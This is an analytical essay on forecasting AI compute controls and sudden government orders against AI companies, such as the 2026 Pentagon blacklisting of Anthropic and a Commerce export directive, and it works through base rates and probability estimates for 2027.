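Location checks are probably the most likely of the three, because BIS could make them a condition of an export license. The H200 rule already requires exporters to have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment. A cap on domestic training would have no similar rule to build on.

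Most laws that use a compute threshold only add duties for developers and don't cap the size of a training run. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish their safety plans. A company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have more duties under both laws, but neither would require it to make the run smaller.

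Such thresholds could still make a later cap easier to introduce, because developers would already be measuring and reporting their computing power. Forecasters should therefore record them as a possible warning sign, separately from caps and licenses.

### Do the data center ballot measures count?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten U.S. states decided 41 local measures restricting data center construction, by CNBC's count, and nearly all went against the industry. AI needs data centers, so a ban on building them could be called a limit on computing power.

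Most of these measures, though, are better classified as land-use rules. A town's ban on data centers applies only to its own land, so a company can build in another county and end up with as many chips as it planned. The ban may also apply equally to a data center that stores bank records. A local measure should count as a compute control only if it limits computing power itself, for example by restricting how many AI chips a site may hold. A statewide ban would be a harder case, because it could leave companies with few good alternatives.

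This choice greatly affects the base rate. Counting each successful measure would raise the number of American compute controls in 2026 from one to around 40. Nearly all would have come on a single day and for similar reasons, so they would not be 40 independent pieces of evidence.

Local restrictions could slow the growth of computing power more than some export rules do. They belong in forecasts of the supply of computing power, but mostly not in forecasts of whether the government will control who may use it.

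### What a new bill says about the chance of a law

Roughly 2 percent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law under their own names, though others have passed as parts of larger bills. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service listed five proposals on chip exports and related investment, counting matching House and Senate bills as one. One of the five, on chip security mechanisms, could lead to location checks. If each proposal had an independent 2 percent chance of becoming law, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 10 percent.

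A committee vote is stronger evidence than introduction that a bill will become law, and passage by one chamber is stronger still. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a company blog post. A bill with that much support has a much better than 2 percent chance of becoming law.

The administration then restricted remote access through the November 2026 rule. A forecaster who watched only the bill could have missed the change, so a question about the policy should cover restrictions made by either a law or a rule.

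The Sanders–Casar bill to pause advanced AI development would severely restrict domestic computing power, but its introduction should have raised the probability of a cap only slightly. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### How forecasters did on compute questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would adopt "new or expanded export controls" in 2025. The controls could cover advanced chips, AI model weights or cloud access to AI computing power. The crowd forecast fell from 56 percent on July 31 to 10 percent in early December.

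That drop is surprising, because the list above has three tightenings in 2025. Two came before the 56 percent forecast, so the crowd evidently did not think they had settled the question. The Affiliates Rule followed in September, but it covers many goods besides chips, and BIS suspended it in November. If the question resolved as "no", the July forecast had a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent, and the December forecast scored 0.01. If it resolved as "yes", the scores were 0.19 and 0.81. The December forecast's score therefore depends on whether a broad rule that lasted six weeks counts under the question's terms.

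Metaculus asked whether the US would restrict compute before 2026, and the question resolved as "no". Since BIS had restricted chip exports several times by then, the question evidently covered something narrower, probably limits inside the United States. Only 12 people made forecasts. Metaculus also asked them when AI systems would be able to develop AI software, and they forecast July 2028 if the US restricted compute and April 2027 if it didn't. Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast because its condition was not met, so it can't be scored.

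Forecasters on another Metaculus question give a 39.9 percent chance of restrictions on US compute capacity before 2050. If the risk were constant over the remaining 23 years, it would be about 2.2 percent a year. The actual risk probably varies, because a serious AI incident or a new president could raise it suddenly.

These questions suggest that "export controls" and "compute restrictions" should never appear under the same headline, because export controls happen almost every year and compute restrictions have not yet happened at the federal level. The questions don't show whether forecasters are good at predicting compute controls.

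### Worked estimates for 2027

**Export rules count as tightened** if BIS issues a rule or written order that makes it significantly harder for foreign customers to obtain AI chips or remote access to them, or if the Affiliates Rule comes back into force.

1. The rate since October 2022 gives 82 percent.
2. A second estimate takes the truce with China into account. One tightening in the 13 months since November 2025 implies a 61 percent chance in a year when the truce holds. If it breaks down, the Affiliates Rule would probably return and other controls might follow, so the chance is perhaps 95 percent.
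3. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the truce lasts through 2027. The second estimate is then (0.6 × 61) + (0.4 × 95), or about 75 percent.
4. The two estimates average 78 percent. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the license requirement, which makes another tightening easier. That justifies a final estimate of about 80 percent.

The chance of a new tightening that is still in force at the end of 2027 is lower. Four of the seven past tightenings stayed largely in place beyond the first few months. That is a rate of just under one a year, which implies a chance of about 60 percent. Controls are also likely to be loosened at some point in 2027. The chance is 76 percent at the long-run rate of loosening and 93 percent at the rate under Trump.

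Forecasters already know some dates to watch. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on January 10. Foreign data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the new threshold have until about February 17 to get a license. Two Emirati AI companies must become American companies by April 6 or apply again to keep their license-free access.

A domestic cap here means a binding federal limit on how much computing power a company may use for AI in the United States, or a requirement to get a license to use more than a certain amount. Reporting requirements and local building bans don't count. After four years without a cap, Laplace's rule gives a 17 percent chance of one in the next year, but four years is too short a record to be a reliable guide. Estimating the chance of each way a cap could come about is a better starting point, although most of those estimates rely on judgment.

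| Route | Calculation | Chance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | 2 serious bills × 1% a year each, divided by 5 because Trump opposes federal AI legislation | 0.4% |
| Emergency order | 5% chance of a severe enough incident × 10% chance that the response includes a cap | 0.5% |
| Agreement with China | 4.6% chance of an agreement × 5% chance that it leads to a binding US cap the same year | 0.2% |

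The figure for an agreement comes from Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 9 percent chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029, or about 4.6 percent a year over two years. The three routes add up to 1.1 percent. Averaging this with the 2.2 percent from the 2050 question gives about 1.6 percent, and anything from 0.5 to 4 percent would be reasonable.

By this calculation, another serious bill would raise the chance of a cap by only 0.2 percentage points. A statement from Trump supporting a cap should have a much larger effect, because it would remove the main reason for dividing the legislative estimate by five and make an executive order more likely. A severe AI incident would raise the chance even more. If one occurred early in 2027, the chance would rise to at least 10 percent under the assumptions in the table.

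## Forecasting sudden orders against AI companies

An order against an AI company is more like a coup or a surprise invasion than a civil war, because a small group makes the decision and has good reason to hide it. Officials can decide on a crackdown within days and keep it secret until the order goes out. Civil wars involve many people, and their preparations usually leave traces that a forecaster can measure.

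### Forecasting coups and other irregular changes of leader

The PITF-sponsored paper *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecasts when political leaders will lose power in ways that break their country's rules. Its data contain 45 such changes in up to 168 countries between March 2001 and March 2014. About 35 percent were classic military coups, and 38 percent followed mass protests.

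The method estimates separately whether a country is at risk at all and how soon a change will come if it is, two questions that most models combine. Whether a country is at risk depends mostly on slow-changing conditions such as wealth and population. The timing depends on faster signals such as protests, inflation and threats between the government and its opponents. Beger and colleagues built seven models of this kind, each on a different theme, and combined them. The model of unrest spreading from neighboring countries received 68 percent of the weight.

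On new data from May 2012 to March 2014, the combined model had an AUC of 0.84, though only eight country-months in the test had a change. At the chosen alarm threshold, the model caught about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its alarms came within six months of one.

On May 8, 2014, the team delivered a live forecast of irregular leadership changes for April to September. Ukraine had the highest probability at 28 percent, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina (19), Yemen (10), Egypt (7) and Thailand (6). Two weeks later, the Thai army seized power. This hit was not very impressive, because a court had removed Thailand's prime minister the day before the forecast. Ukraine elected a new president in May without another irregular change.

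A reader of the team's blog post, Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), asked whether the forecast had implied a more than 90 percent chance that Thailand would have no irregular change. Beger confirmed that it had and explained that such events are very rare. The 45 changes work out to about 1 percent per country every six months, so a forecast of 6 percent put Thailand at about six times the average risk.

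Speed was another limit. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) describes six-month forecasts issued every month during 2015, between five days and two weeks after each forecast period began. This schedule is fast for a conflict model, but some orders against AI companies would be over before the next update.

The model's task was probably easier with protests than with coup plots. Its forecast for Ukraine rose tenfold between November 2013 and the president's flight in February 2014, while huge crowds were in the streets. Journalists have much less to report when officers are planning a coup or officials are drafting an order.

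### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, shows that intelligence about a leader's plans can add to a statistical forecast. PITF's definition of instability does not cover an invasion by another state, and a model based on conflict history would mainly have predicted more of the low-level war under way in eastern Ukraine since 2014. Troop movements were also ambiguous, because Russia had massed around 100,000 troops near the border in spring 2021 and then withdrawn some of them. When the build-up resumed that fall, the most recent precedent was a false alarm.

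American intelligence agencies had evidence of Russia's intentions. In early December 2021, *The Washington Post* reported their assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. On February 18, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

French officials could see the same troops but were more skeptical. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, later said that French intelligence services had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to make Russia choose another option. They were right about the cost, but Russia invaded anyway. Many American officials made a different mistake, expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

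Forecasters who ask whether a crackdown would serve a government's interests can make the same error as the French. Evidence of what officials have decided is much more useful, but outsiders seldom have any except leaks and public threats.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Before 2026, official records would have made Anthropic look like an unlikely target. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025, the Pentagon also awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million.

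That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

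Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to giving any company a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael added in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

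On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. The threats also belong on different escalation ladders, because blacklisting is a crackdown and compelled production is a step toward a takeover. A forecasting question about only one of them would have missed part of the risk.

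Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Michael wrote his memo on March 2, three days after the announcements, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Negotiations were still going on, and on the morning of March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." Even someone who had read the private emails could have misjudged how the dispute would end.

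### Why two courts reached different results

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On March 26, District Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation and the related orders. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). A forecasting question about whether Anthropic would still be "designated" on May 1 therefore had to specify which law.

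| | California court, August 27 | Washington appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
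| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The courts also disagreed about the technical risk. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use old ones forever. The appeals court also read the 2018 law to mean that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the government's terms or risk a designation.

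Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Claude in defense work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

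Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. These precedents show that a reversal is possible, but to estimate how likely it is, a forecaster also needs to know how many similar rulings the full court left in place.

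Congress could also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defense bill that, as of July, would prohibit the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### A voluntary order, then a compulsory directive

On May 21, the White House shelved its planned order on AI safety, and on June 2 Trump signed a version with a voluntary review. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the administration had decided not to compel AI companies.

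Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export directive covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government cited national security, and the Congressional Research Service linked the directive to advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic disputed the security concerns but suspended Fable 5, according to *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026). The article appeared shortly after midnight Eastern time on June 13, so Anthropic had at most a day to comply and perhaps only a few hours.

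The legal basis was the department's authority over exports. Under export rules, officials can tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular product, as they did with Nvidia's H20 chip. The government did not publish the June directive, so outsiders can't check which provision it relied on.

An export restriction may force a company to shut down a model altogether if the company can't quickly establish its users' nationalities. An online model has users in many countries, and releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

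Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The restrictions had lasted 18 days, so a forecasting question that checked only whether they were in force at the end of each quarter could have missed them.

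### What outsiders could see beforehand

The table lists the main public signs before each act.

| Act | A month before | A week before | A day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting of Anthropic, February 27 | Hegseth's January 9 memo requiring "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts | Press reports of the dispute, and Amodei's interview with *The New York Times* | Press reports of the ultimatum, and Amodei's refusal |
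| Voluntary review order, June 2 | Anthropic's talks with the White House about its Mythos model | The canceled signing | No clear new sign |
| Export directive, June 12 | Official confirmation that the White House was studying a mandatory review of new models | The voluntary order of June 2 | No known public threat |

A month before the blacklisting, a careful reader could have predicted a dispute over Anthropic's contract, because the Pentagon had a new rule that the company was unwilling to follow. But losing the contract would have seemed far more likely than a ban across the federal government. The ultimatum made a blacklisting a serious possibility only three days before it happened.

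The signs before the June directive were misleading. The mandatory review discussed in May would have applied to several developers, and the June 2 order seemed to make compulsory action less likely. The directive came from a different department, under an existing law. Forecasters therefore need to track what each agency can already do on its own, even when the White House has just chosen a voluntary policy.

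### Notice in Europe and China

How much warning a company gets depends more on the procedure than on the country.

| Case | First public threat or formal step | Compulsory act | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Ultimatum, February 24, 2026 | Blacklisting, February 27 | 3 days |
| US Commerce Department and Anthropic | None known | Export directive, June 12, 2026 | None |
| Italian data protection authority and ChatGPT | None known | Order to stop processing Italians' data, March 2023 | None |
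| Italian data protection authority and DeepSeek | Request for information, January 28, 2025 | Block, January 30 | 2 days |
| European Commission and X | Formal investigation, December 2023 | Fine, December 2025 | 2 years |
| Chinese internet regulator and Didi | Security review, July 2, 2021 | Order to remove the app from stores, July 4 | 2 days |

X is a social network and Didi a ride-hailing company, but their cases show how the two regulators work. The Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act, published preliminary findings after seven months and issued its decision 17 months later. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must also issue preliminary findings and give the developer of a general-purpose AI model a chance to reply before fining it. The Act lets the Commission request information, evaluate a model and demand that a developer restrict or withdraw it. Forecasters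 can update their predictions during a long investigation, although its opening may surprise them.

National authorities in Europe can act much faster. Italy's data protection authority gave DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, 20 days to answer its questions, but ordered a block two days later because it considered the company's reply inadequate. Forecasters who treat "EU enforcement" as one slow process would miss such orders.

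In China, companies may receive warnings that outsiders never see. Regulators had reportedly urged Didi in private to delay its listing on the New York Stock Exchange. The company went ahead, and the public review began two days later. Since 2023, many providers of generative AI services in China have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can keep a model off the market by withholding approval, without issuing a public order. A small number of visible crackdowns would therefore be weak evidence that the Chinese state rarely intervenes.

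### One company, two disputes and five acts

If the blacklisting and the export directive count as one act each, the federal government has taken two compulsory acts against American AI developers since January 2023. That is about 0.51 a year, which implies a 40 percent chance of at least one in the next year. Counting only 2026 raises the rate to 2.15 a year and the chance to 88 percent.

The number of events is also open to debate. The California court treated the Pentagon dispute as three acts: Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation under the 2010 law. Adding the designation under the 2018 law and the export directive brings the total to five, all aimed at one company.

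| What counts as one event | Events | Chance of another in a year, from the record since January 2023 | Chance from 2026 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each legal act | 5 | 72% | Over 99% |
| Each dispute | 2 | 40% | 88% |
| Each company targeted | 1 | 22% | 66% |

Disputes are the best unit to count because the formula assumes that one event does not make another more likely. Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and both designations came from the same dispute within a week, and many agencies then cut off Claude because the president had told them to. Counting each agency's decision would add events but little evidence about the chance of a new dispute.

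The two disputes may not be fully independent either. Anthropic was involved in both, and distrust from the first may have made officials quicker to act in the second. Its models' capabilities may also have attracted attention both times. But different departments acted, for different reasons and under different laws. Chance is also a plausible explanation for Anthropic's involvement in both, because two disputes falling at random among five leading American developers would have a one in five chance of involving the same company.

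This matters for forecasts about particular companies. If the past rate is split equally among the five companies, each has a risk of about 10 percent a year. Using only each company's own record would put Anthropic's risk at 40 percent and the other four at zero. A compromise is to start each company at the average rate, treat that as five years of evidence, and add its own record. This puts Anthropic's risk at about 24 percent and each of the others at about 5 percent. The chance that at least one of the other four becomes a target in a given year is about 20 percent.

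These figures exclude foreign companies. In January 2025, the Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, and several federal agencies banned DeepSeek from their devices that winter. Including these two disputes would raise the estimate based on the record since 2023 from 40 to 64 percent. American and foreign companies should have separate forecasts because the political and legal obstacles to acting against an American company are greater.

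### A worked estimate for 2027

The event to forecast is a new compulsory federal action against an American AI developer in 2027. It must be at least as forceful as a blacklisting and must come from a new dispute. Reissuing an old designation of Anthropic does not count, and neither do investigations, fines or industry-wide rules.

1. The 88 percent figure is too high because the period it covers was chosen after the events. As with the chip rules, the change of president is a better dividing line. The two disputes since January 20, 2025, give a rate of 1.06 a year and a 65 percent chance.
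2. The two earlier years had no such dispute. They deserve less weight because the administration was different and AI models were less capable, but the same laws were mostly available. Counting them as one year gives a rate of about 0.69 and a 50 percent chance.
3. As a check, estimate each route to a new act separately. The inputs are judgments.

| Route | Calculation | Chance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
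| Export order on a model | 60% serious security concern about a new model × 40% compulsory response | 24% |
| Blacklisting over contract terms | 30% major dispute × 40% blacklisting | 12% |
| Emergency order after an AI incident, or another route | Direct judgment | 10% |

4. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.76 × 0.88 × 0.90), or about 40 percent. Averaging this with the 50 percent from step 2 gives 45 percent.

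Any probability from 30 to 65 percent would be reasonable. The estimate could be too high if companies settle more disputes in private, because a government has no need to issue an order when a company gives in to a threat. It could be too low if new models alarm officials more often than models did in 2026.

A 45 percent chance over a year works out to about 5 percent a month, or 1 percent a week. A forecaster who gave 1 percent for the week of June 12 might have been well calibrated, just as 6 percent for Thailand could have been the right forecast. Forecasters should raise the probability sharply only when evidence about a particular decision appears.

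If a public ultimatum is 50 times as likely in the week before an order as in any other week, an ultimatum would raise the estimated weekly risk of an order from about 1 to 36 percent. The estimate should not go much higher without more evidence, because some ultimatums end in a deal. The lack of an ultimatum is less informative. If half of all orders come without one, as in 2026, a week without an ultimatum is still about half as risky as an average week.

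The court case should affect the estimate less than its prominence suggests. If the full appeals court ruled for Anthropic and this halved the risk of blacklisting over contract terms, the overall estimate would fall by only about two percentage points, because Commerce could still issue an export order like the one in June.

Since a warning may come too late, customers may do better to prepare without waiting for one. Suppose a business relies on one developer's model. Keeping a tested alternative costs $10,000 a year but would prevent $500,000 of losses if the model became unavailable. The alternative is worth keeping if the annual risk of losing the model is above 2 percent. If the 24 percent risk of an export order is spread evenly over five developers, each faces a risk of about 5 percent, so the business should keep an alternative ready all year.
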